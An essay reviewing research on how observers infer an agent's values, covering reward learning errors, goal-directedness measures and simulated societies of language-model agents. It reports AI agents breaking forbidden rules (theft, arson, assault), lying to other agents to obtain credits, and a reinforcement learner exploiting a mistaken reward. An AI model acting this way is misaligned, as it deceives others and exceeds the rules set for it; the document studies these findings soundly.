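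Their model has three states, which we can call waiting, the means and the end. Waiting has a reward of 0, the means has −1 and the end has a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with only a small probability, ε, at each step, and then arrives at the means. From there it can stay or go on to the end, which always returns it to waiting. The best policy is to keep moving. Its average reward per step is

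ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, and someone mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward goes to the means and stays there, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward. With these numbers, a mistaken reward for the means of anything above about 0.99, rather than 5, would lead to the same policy, even though that is less than 1% of the reward for the end. This is because the agent can collect the reward for the means at every step, but can reach the end only about once every hundred steps.

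Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture of a state's reward and its value, where value includes the rewards the agent expects later. In the example, the means has a value about 97 higher than waiting, because the end is only one step away. If the mistaken reward function gives weight β to value and 1 − β to the true reward, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 2%. They prove that for any fixed minimum of β above zero, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Small errors can be harmless when the end is easier to reach. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, for example, the agent would get stuck only if the means had a reward above 1.25.

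Marklund and colleagues also explain how the confusion could arise. One common way to learn a reward function is to ask people to choose between short sequences of events, and to assume that they consider only the rewards within each sequence. But people also care about where a sequence leads. If people's choices reflect both, and the comparisons cover single steps from the same state and link all the states, they prove that with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state model with ε at 0.01, the resulting agent gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

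Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in practice, an agent that Ibarz and others trained on Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. Climbing a ladder is a step towards the key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorems cover only the three-state model, though, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real cases. They think the danger is greatest where agents can visit the end only rarely but can stay at the means as long as they like.

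Convergence makes it easier to mistake what an agent builds for what it ultimately wants. If nearly all agents build furnaces, a visitor will find furnaces more often than anything else but learn the least from them about what their builders want. However, an agent that wanted furnaces for their own sake would keep building them, and its valley might never contain a paperclip.

### What a policy reveals when the environment is unknown

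The reverse problem is to infer what an agent's policy reveals about its environment when its reward function is already known. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that an optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits about its environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each state. In an environment with three states and two actions, that is 3 bits.

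The observer starts out not knowing what any action does, and treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. A policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. Harwood and colleagues show that each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. If one policy is best in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions on which it differs from another policy produces an environment where the other policy is best. Ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of them, which provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

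The result holds for any non-constant reward function over states, whether the agent maximises discounted, finite-horizon or average reward. It assumes an agent that sees the whole state, keeps no memory and never randomises. The observer must also know what the agent would do in every state, but a single run may not visit them all.

An agent that wants clips and one that wants staples may have completely different policies in the same environment, even though the number of bits is the same for both. But because every policy is equally likely to be best whatever the reward function, an observer who knows neither the environment nor the reward learns nothing about the reward from the policy alone. For example, an agent that pulls the left of two unlabelled levers may want clips and have a left lever that makes clips, or want staples and have a left lever that makes staples.

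Real visitors usually know some of the effects of actions, such as that digging makes holes and that presses bend wire, so they don't consider every possible effect equally likely. A visitor who knew exactly how the valley worked could learn at most n log₂ m bits about the agent's values from its policy, or 20 bits with ten states and four actions. The visitor would learn nothing if every set of values they considered possible would produce the same policy in that valley.

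## Counterfactual tests of whether an agent's values made the difference

An observer who can't tell what an agent values by looking at its environment could run an experiment. A value swap replaces the agent's values and keeps everything else the same. Other experiments remove the agent, or keep its values and change what its actions do. These experiments can give opposite results for the same system.

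### A river, a thermostat and a power station

Suppose a river forks and most of its water takes the steeper channel, which leads to a lake that would dry up without the river. The river has no values to swap, but an engineer could change where the steeper channel leads by redirecting its far end into a pit. Most of the water at the fork would still take the steeper channel, at least until the pit filled and the water backed up.

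A thermostat switches on a heater whenever a room is colder than its setting. If it is 5 degrees outside, removing the thermostat leaves the heater off, and the room cools to 5 degrees. The nearest thing to a value swap is to change the setting from 18 to 22 degrees, which makes the room four degrees warmer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which someone makes the heater cool the room instead. The thermostat would keep switching it on because the room is too cold, and the room would get colder.

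Suppose the paperclip agent and the staple agent each spend their first year building the same power station on the stream. If we removed either agent, its valley would have no station. Swapping their values wouldn't change the station, so D_t, the distance between the forecasts for the two valleys, would be zero at the end of the year. If either agent learned beforehand that the stream was about to dry up, it would build a wood-burning plant instead.

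| System | Remove it | Swap its values | Change what its actions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | The lake dries up | There are no values to swap | The water takes the same channel |
| Thermostat | The room cools to 5 degrees | The room is four degrees warmer | It keeps switching the device on |
| Either agent | There is no power station | The station is the same | It builds a different plant |

The size of a swap's effect therefore doesn't show whether an agent was at work. A swap can change nothing even when there was an agent. Removing the river or changing the thermostat's setting has a large effect, but few people would call a river or a thermostat an agent.

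The swap shows only that it made no difference whether the agent wanted clips or staples. It doesn't show that the agents' values had nothing to do with the power station, because Gallow's result that some desires favour any given act over another implies that other values would have led to a different choice. For example, an agent that wanted the stream to run freely would have built nothing.

### Overdetermined effects

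On the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. This theory has trouble with what philosophers call overdetermination, such as when two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If we take away either stone, the other still breaks the window, so the theory implies that neither stone was a cause.

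Removing an agent can mislead us in the same way. Suppose the two agents share a valley and a crew of robots, and each orders the crew to build a power station. The crew would still build it if we removed either agent, but not if we removed both.

Suppose a paperclip agent orders a crew to build a station in a valley, and a staple agent would have given the same order if the paperclip agent hadn't. Without the paperclip agent, the station would still be built, even though the crew was following that agent's order. Philosophers call this preemption. A common remedy is to hold the other possible causes fixed. If we keep the staple agent silent, as it actually was, then removing the paperclip agent leaves the valley without a station.

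The value swap is a little different, because each agent has only one set of values at a time. It is like replacing a red stone with a blue one of the same weight. The window still breaks, which shows that the stone's colour didn't matter but doesn't show that the stone itself didn't. An agent's values would overdetermine the power station if the agent wanted both clips and staples and would have built the station for either one. It would still build the station if one of these desires were removed, but would have no reason to if both were.

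### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent using the test that the river and the thermostat failed. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

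The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can try to go left or right. The squares are icy, and the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows how its best choice changes with the ice and the cheese.

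| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

Kenton and colleagues draw this as a diagram with two rows. In the lower row, an arrow runs from the mouse's decision, D, to its position, X, and another from X to the mouse's utility, U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The upper row has a mechanism for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. D's mechanism is the mouse's decision rule, X's is the chance of slipping, and U's is the chance that the cheese is on the right. An arrow runs down from each mechanism to its variable.

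Two more arrows run along the upper row to the decision rule, one from the chance of slipping and one from the location of the cheese, because changing either can change what the mouse decides. These arrows run from the consequences of the decision back to the decision rule, in the opposite direction to those in the lower row. Kenton and colleagues draw no arrows along the upper row for a system with no agents.

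The same method can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it only uses. If its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. A visitor could apply this test to the power station. If electricity became useless for making clips, the paperclip agent would no longer care whether the stream could drive a turbine, but an agent that wanted electricity for its own sake would still care.

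To find out whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies the first and watches the second. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally, can respond to the experimenter's changes, and don't switch between equally good policies for no reason.

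When its assumptions fail, the procedure can make mistakes, such as treating two agents that share a utility as one agent. Its results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out an agent's utility but includes a variable that directly affects it, the procedure labels that variable as the utility. If a model of the valleys included electricity but left out what each agent values it for, the procedure would therefore label electricity as both agents' utility and miss the difference between their values.

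Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. The thermostat doesn't adapt when its heater becomes a cooler, but designers who had known about the change would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards the same way, because the finished policy usually stays the same when its actions have new effects, but retraining would produce a different policy.

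In the three-variable model of the mouse, swapping the mouse's values can be equivalent to moving the cheese. Suppose one mouse wants to avoid cheese that is on the right with probability 0.9, and another wants cheese that is on the left with probability 0.9. The two mice have the same expected utility for going left and the same expected utility for going right, so both go left. Telling the two changes apart would require a separate variable for the location of the cheese.

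### How well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose measuring goal-directedness by degree instead of with a yes-or-no test. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to maximise that function. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

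To turn a utility function into predictions, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies cover everything from clumsy to perfect agents while assuming as little as possible about how they behave. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, picks the one that best predicts the system's actual policy, π, and compares it with a random guess:

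MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | o_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here U is the utility function, D is a decision, o_D is what the system observes before making it, and n_D is the number of options. E_π averages over what the system actually does, and π′ ranges over the policies used as predictions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of 0.

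A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable. Replacing a utility function with its exact opposite doesn't change a policy's score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random, but they use the simpler version.

MacDermott and colleagues tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent tries to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent's policy more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They then widened the goal from one square to four. The best policy's MEG with respect to the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. They explain the overall fall by noting that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that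 the agent was aiming at it.

When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behavior better. An observer could therefore correctly conclude that an agent was strongly goal-directed but misidentify its goal.

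One of their theorems applies to the power station. Suppose a decision can affect a target only through some intermediate variable. Then the policy's MEG, taken over every possible utility function of each variable, is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. So if the station affects the number of clips only by supplying electricity, the paperclip agent's MEG is at least as high for electricity as for clips. The same is true of the staple agent, with staples in place of clips. MEG can therefore provide evidence of goal-directedness even where a value swap shows no difference.

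MEG and the definition in *Discovering Agents* give different results for the rock in the pipe. Suppose we treat the rock's size as a choice among eight, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock then gets the highest possible MEG for stopping the water, log 8 (about 2.08), because MEG depends only on what the system does, not on what it would do in a different pipe. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not generalise to new circumstances, and suggest applying it to changed environments as future work.

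*Measuring Goal-Directedness* argues that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, because the procedure finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in an equivalent diagram without those labels. The paper's own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), avoids that problem but still depends on the choice of variables. If we use it to measure a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Random twitching counted as rational for the same reason when an agent could have values over complete histories.

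The response test seems better for deciding whether a system is an agent, because it rules out lucky rocks. But it requires control over the environment and a way to let the system learn about the changes. MEG also requires trying different policies in the environment, so a visitor who can only look around a valley can't use either method.

### Improbable outcomes and persistent ones

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures how improbable an outcome would be if nothing were aiming at it. Yudkowsky ranks all possible states by the agent's preferences and finds the proportion that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-two logarithm of that proportion.

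Suppose a valley without an agent would be equally likely to end the year in any of 1,024 states, and only four of these are at least as good for making clips as the state with the power station. The paperclip agent then exerted log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits of optimization. If the same four states are best for making staples, the staple agent also exerted 8 bits. Yudkowsky's measure thus quantifies the result of a removal test, and swapping the agent's values needn't change that result.

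The score in bits measures how unlikely the agent's goal was to be met without the agent, not how much the agent changed its environment. One reader imagined an AI that only wants to stop a certain coin from landing heads. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. It scores only about one bit, because the coin had a 50% chance of not landing heads anyway. An agent in a valley could flatten everything there and get the same score if its goal was equally likely to be met without it.

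A single outcome can also be lucky. A gambler who wins a million-to-one lottery scores about 20 bits if we rank outcomes by money won. Another reader proposed averaging the score over the outcomes the optimiser is likely to produce, which would greatly reduce the effect of one lucky win. A third reader pointed out that a 10-bit outcome could be evidence against an optimiser if we knew that any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits.

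Yudkowsky's measure also requires us to know what the agent wants. We could say of any string of thirty coin flips that some mind wanted it. Yudkowsky therefore requires that assuming a mind with certain preferences improves our predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity. There must also be no better explanation that doesn't involve optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to add that it wants to. The same reasoning excludes the river, since "water runs downhill" is enough to explain its behaviour.

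Flint's definition, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, does include the river. Flint says a system optimises if it reliably heads for one of a few target states, even when something disturbs it. If someone carries a bucket of water from the lake back up to the river, the water will run down to the lake again. *Defining optimization*, a set of notes on the subject, calls such cases "boring optimization" and says most definitions would include them. The rock in the pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't return if someone knocked it out.

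Flint considers the system as a whole, so it may have no separate part to call the agent. This helps with systems like the river, where nothing in the system steers it, but a value swap requires a part whose values can be replaced. Flint adds that some systems are easy to redirect towards a different target, a property close to the retargetability that Turner and Tadepalli study. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this property is enough to locate an agent's decisions, since changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome.

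### What a value swap has to replace

Skalse (2018) argues in *Two agents can have the same source code* that identical programs can optimise different utility functions. Suppose two copies of an agent with the goal "gain resources" share an environment. Each copy tries to get the resources for itself, so they push the environment towards different states. If a utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, the copies must be optimising different functions.

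Suppose two copies of an agent, Alice and Bob, share a valley with ten steel ingots, and each runs the instruction "put as many ingots as possible in my store". If Alice has seven ingots and Bob has three, that state is worth 7 to Alice and 3 to Bob. One reader of Skalse's post noted that the program doesn't assign values to states of the world until we specify which agent "me" refers to.

Another reader argued that an agent doesn't need an explicit notion of itself for this to happen, because its location can be enough. Two identical thermostats set to 18 degrees each heat the room they are in. Swapping them would change nothing, because each setting applies to whichever room the sensor is in.

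Exchanging programs isn't always the same as exchanging values. If Alice and Bob exchange programs, nothing changes, because the programs are identical. If they exchange utility functions over states of the world, Alice starts filling Bob's store and Bob starts filling Alice's. A program can also change without the agent's values changing. If Alice's store is the northern one, replacing "my store" with "the northern store" changes her program but not how she ranks the possible states of the valley. The replacement would make a difference only if she moved to another store.

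One reader doubted that very intelligent copies would stay in conflict, because neither would know which copy it was before observing anything, so each could adopt a weighted sum of both copies' selfish utilities. Skalse replied that agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate whenever agreement would leave them better off than conflict, so the argument isn't specific to copies. Another reader pointed out that an agent might not know it had a copy, or might be unable to rewrite its goals before observing anything. If the copies did merge their goals, swapping their utility functions would no longer have any effect.

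How we should swap agents' values depends on whether the agents share an environment. Two paperclip agents in separate valleys each want clips in their own valley. They care about different clips, but it is natural to say that they have the same values, because each wants the same thing for its own valley. A swap can then replace the instruction "make clips here" with "make staples here". In a shared valley, we also have to specify whose clips and whose staples each agent wants.

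The part of the system that makes decisions must also use the new values. For the thermostat, turning the dial is enough. But if a system learned its policy from rewards and no longer learns, changing the reward doesn't affect what it does. If its valley stays the same after such a swap, the reason might only be that the experimenter changed the reward too late. To test the effect of the reward, the experimenter would have to retrain the system with the new one.

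## Experiments that hold the environment fixed and change the agents

In a simulation, researchers can approximate a value swap by putting different agents in copies of the same environment and comparing the results. To isolate the effect of values, the copies must start in the same state, and the agents must be equally capable and actually differ in their values. Researchers also have to repeat each run, because two worlds with identical agents can end up different by chance.

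Suppose every settlement in a simulation has a 50% chance of collapsing, whatever its members want. If researchers ran one settlement of paperclip agents and one of staple agents, there would be a 50% chance that exactly one collapsed, and the researchers might attribute the difference to the agents' values. With five settlements of each kind, the chance that all five of one kind would collapse and all five of the other would survive is 1 in 512.

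### Three reward functions for one climate

In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained agents to set policy in a simple model of the world's climate and economy, giving each group of agents a different reward function. The model tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Once a year, the agent can make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, slow economic growth, do both, or do neither.

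Without further intervention, the model always drifts towards one of two states. In the green state, output and renewable knowledge grow forever. In the black state, output stagnates, renewable energy disappears and a lot of excess carbon stays in the air. An episode ends early if carbon rises above a maximum or output falls below a minimum.

| Reward function | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Distance | More each year the further the model is from the limits |
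| Policy cost | The same, but halved in a year with one policy and quartered in a year with both |
| Sparse | 1 for reaching the green state, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise |

Wolf and colleagues used four learning algorithms, with three random seeds each. The agents had nearly the same neural network and the same amount of training. From many of the starting states, all the agents that reached the green state began with similar actions. Wolf and colleagues also report that the mix of the first 50 actions was the same under all three reward functions. About 75% of these actions combined cheaper renewables with slower growth, and the other 25% only made renewables cheaper. Later the agents' behavior varied more, and those with the policy-cost reward did nothing as often as they could.

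This suggests a common phase of about fifty years. During that phase, the policy-cost agents' mix of actions earned them roughly 0.75 × ¼ + 0.25 × ½, or 31%, of the reward they would have received in the same states for doing nothing. The sacrifice makes sense if early action leads to the green state, where an agent can collect the full reward every year without intervening. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the environment has a natural bottleneck.

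The evidence for the shared mix is narrow, though. The accompanying chart shows sample runs from only one of the four algorithms, DQN. Wolf and colleagues say the reward function generally made more difference to agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn only from experience gathered with their current policy. Agents that share the same mix may also take different actions in a given year. If one agent slowed growth in the first decade and another waited until the second, their economies would differ in between.

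Part of the similarity in first actions also comes from comparing only agents that reached the green state. If every route there passes through a bottleneck, all the agents that arrive must have taken similar steps. The agents that failed may have started differently. From some starting states, the DQN agents seemed certain to fail whatever their reward, because carbon would cross its limit.

Changing the reward also changed how well the agents learned. PPO did better than the other algorithms with the distance reward but worse with the other two rewards. An agent with a sparse reward gets little feedback, so it may do badly because it hasn't learned how to get that reward.

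The larger problem is that all three reward functions favour much the same outcome. An agent rewarded for putting carbon into the air would have had little reason to make renewables cheaper. The random rewards that Harris and Suo gave their maze agents cover a much wider range of values. The climate experiment is still a fairly clean test of whether agents with the same goal, but different aversions to the cost of reaching it, start in the same way, and the DQN agents appear to.

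### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in a much richer environment, a simulated town with more than 40 locations. It ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents controlled by language models. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. The map, rules, tools, starting resources and agents' roles were the same in every town.

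Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal credits, although the rules forbid theft, violence and arson. Agents can propose changes to the town's constitution, which pass with 70% approval.

Akkil and colleagues counted a crime each time an agent successfully punched another, stole credits or set fire to a building. They report no crimes in the Claude town and 237 in the mixed one. The other crime totals in the table come from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune.

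| Model | Survivors out of ten | Crimes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 15 |

How different the towns look depends on what we record. The Claude and Gemini towns ended with the same number of survivors, but their crime counts differed more than those of any other pair. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns both ended up empty with no new laws, but the Grok agents fought each other and were all dead within four days, while the GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules and lasted about a week.

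The towns began to differ on the first day, at least in how the agents treated each other. The Claude agents passed about a dozen measures, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours and the victim hit back. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day.

Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against a record of every credit transfer. In every town except the GPT-5-mini one, they found agents that asked others for credits, claiming to have none left, when they still had some. There were 18 such cases in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These numbers are rough, because a lie told to five agents counts five times, and the Claude agents had much longer to tell lies than the Grok agents.

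Even the town with no crimes had agents that lied to get resources. This only weakly supports Bostrom's claim that agents with different goals will seek resources, because every agent was told in its instructions that it needed credits to stay alive.

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and report that the numbers varied but each town's overall character stayed the same. They don't give the number of runs or the size of the variation, and their detailed results come from one run of each town, which they chose as representative. We therefore can't tell whether another run of the mixed town would have left no survivors or six. They decline to rank the models or to make causal claims about them.

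All six authors work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, and they use the results to argue that AI developers need long tests of this kind. They released their instructions and logs, so other researchers can check the analysis.

### A different model is more than different values

Akkil and colleagues changed the model but gave every agent the same ultimate goal in its instructions, which was to live, explore, thrive and find fulfilment. This is nearly the opposite of a value swap. Models differ in their abilities, habits and training as well as in any values they have learned. Each agent's instructions also included the name of the model it was running on, and the Grok agents used a version that doesn't reason before acting.

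Angelo reports that the agents in the GPT-5-mini town forgot to prioritise their own survival. They might not have valued it, or they might have been bad at keeping track of their energy, although their instructions included a warning that they would die without it.

Akkil and colleagues argue that the rate of rule-breaking depended on an agent's model and not on its role. A risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions in the all-Grok town, but in only 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. But agents with the same model could also differ greatly. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, while Anchor committed three. Anchor broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions, less often than one of the GPT-5-mini agents. The difference among the Gemini agents might be due to their roles or to luck, and a single run can't separate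 the two.

An agent's neighbours may also affect its behaviour. Agents that ran on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that how well an agent follows the rules depends partly on the norms of those around it. Their clearest example is Kade, a risk researcher that ran on Claude and broke no rules in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora and stealing from it twice.

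This could have happened without any change in Kade's values. An agent can have a policy of retaliating against anyone who burns down its home, even if no one ever does. The all-Claude town had no fires, so it provided no evidence of how Kade would respond to one.

The numbers are also small. Kade broke three rules in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If it had broken rules independently at that rate in the all-Claude town, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of breaking none in the 1,826 actions it took there. The number of fires is also uncertain, because Akkil and colleagues attribute 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

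*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) also compared models, but in a world simple enough that we can calculate what would be best under different values. Its 225 agents live in nine blocks that hold up to 50 each. Each resident's utility depends on ρ, the share of their block's places that are taken, and equals 2ρ up to ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 − ρ above that. The best arrangement has 25 agents in every block, which gives each a utility of 1.

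Suppose one block has 20 residents and another has 30.

| Move | Mover's utility | Total for both blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | No change | 43.00 |
| One agent moves to the fuller block | Rises from 0.80 to 0.88 | 41.72 |
| One agent moves to the emptier block | Falls from 0.90 to 0.84 | 44.32 |

A selfish agent moves from the emptier block to the fuller one and makes the imbalance worse, while an altruistic agent moves from the fuller block to the emptier one and reduces it. Agents that care differently about their neighbours can therefore change the same city in opposite ways from the first move.

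Li and colleagues told their agents to consider both their own utility and the total, and let them decide how to weigh the two. Some models, such as o3-mini, put themselves first, while others, such as Gemini-2.5-pro and DeepSeek-R1, favoured the group even when this lowered their own utility. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' intrinsic social tendencies. But the personal gain from a move is much easier to calculate than its effect on everyone else, so a model that is bad at such calculations could look selfish. The more selfish models also became more altruistic when the agents could use a shared message board, so the same model could produce a different city if its surroundings changed slightly.

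Another approach keeps the model fixed and changes only the agents' values. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes a community of simulated residents who explore, deal with factories and use resources, with GPT-4o as the main model. The experimenters control the residents' values, using ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across cultures. This isolates the effect of values better than comparing Claude with Grok does.

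Even then, researchers have to show that the values caused the result. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern in a society of such agents doesn't by itself identify the rule that produced it. The paper proposes intervening on the supposed cause, measuring the effect, and checking that the effect persists with other models and other wordings of the instructions.

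### The same society ten times

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same society ten times to find out how much of a society's development is luck. Each run began with the same 50 agents, all using the language model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona, which was a description of an invented person. The agents had no task, but they could post in public, send private messages, join group chats and write notes for themselves. The runs differed only because the model chooses its words partly at random, which also affected the timing of the agents' turns.

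In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two agents stayed in contact for at least seven hourly periods in a row. Of the 37 measures they tracked, 32 were stable across the runs, including the rate at which new contacts became lasting pairs. The five unstable measures included the tendency to prefer partners from the same region.

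Luck had more influence on which agents paired up. Each agent had 3.2 lasting partners on average, which makes about 80 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225. If these had formed at random, any two runs would have shared about five pairs. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as Alisch and colleagues expected by chance, after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. But when they ran the same personas ten times on another model, Llama 4 Scout, only 11 pairs formed in three or more runs, compared with about 21 expected by chance.

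The ten societies, then, had very similar overall statistics. Their records of who talked to whom would look quite different, even though nobody's values had changed. Comparing these records for one run of clip-lovers and one run of staple-lovers would therefore show a big difference even if values had no effect. D_t would be zero in that case, but researchers can estimate the probabilities behind it only by repeating the runs.

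Alisch and colleagues also changed the personas and the model separately. The table shows the average number of lasting partners per agent, out of a possible 49. Each set of personas has a name, and the first row is the main experiment.

| Personas | Model | Runs | Lasting partners per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Qwen3.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| PersonaHub or Anthology | Qwen3.5 | 5 each | About 5 |
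| Twin-2K-500 | Qwen3.5 | 5 | 13 |
| Nemotron | Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron | GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 |
| Nemotron | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 |

Changing the personas while keeping the same model raised the average from about 3 to as much as 13, while changing the model and keeping the same personas raised it to as much as 39. The two highest figures come from single runs, but they are far outside the range of chance variation in the main experiment. Two societies of agents with the same personas can therefore differ greatly because of the model alone. Changing the personas doesn't isolate the effect of values either, since a persona can include biographical and demographic details.

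In a further experiment, Alisch and colleagues created one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, paired it with each of twenty ordinary agents, and tested combinations of one agent's persona with the other's accumulated memory. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian persona moved its scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's scores. Giving it the authoritarian agent's memory while keeping its own persona moved its scores slightly further.

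Memory had a strong effect in a running society too. The authoritarian agent had stopped taking part by the end of its run. When Alisch and colleagues gave its memory and conversation history to an ordinary agent, that agent also did nothing for the next 24 hours, even though it kept its own persona. In an otherwise identical run without this change, the ordinary agent took 49 actions.

Rewriting only an agent's description may therefore leave much of what drives its behavior unchanged. Swapping the description before the agent has any memories could have a much larger effect than making the same swap a month later. Alisch and colleagues caution that all these exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent, society and model, and that another agent's persona might outweigh its memory.

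The agents in this study could only communicate and had no natural resources to exploit, so the environment they changed consisted of each other and their messages. The researchers work for Prior Computers, a company that hasn't released the software that runs the societies, so others can't easily repeat the experiment.

### Whether agents hold the values they are given

Telling an agent to value something doesn't ensure that it will. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 agents personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values (which emphasise physical and economic security) to self-expression.

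Pairs of agents held nearly 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and changes to the retirement age. The agents kept summaries of their earlier conversations. A separate language model then judged each agent's values from what the agent had said. In the table, the middle column gives the share of agents that clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, and the last column gives the share whose values changed over the full set of conversations.

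| Model | Expressed their assigned values | Changed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

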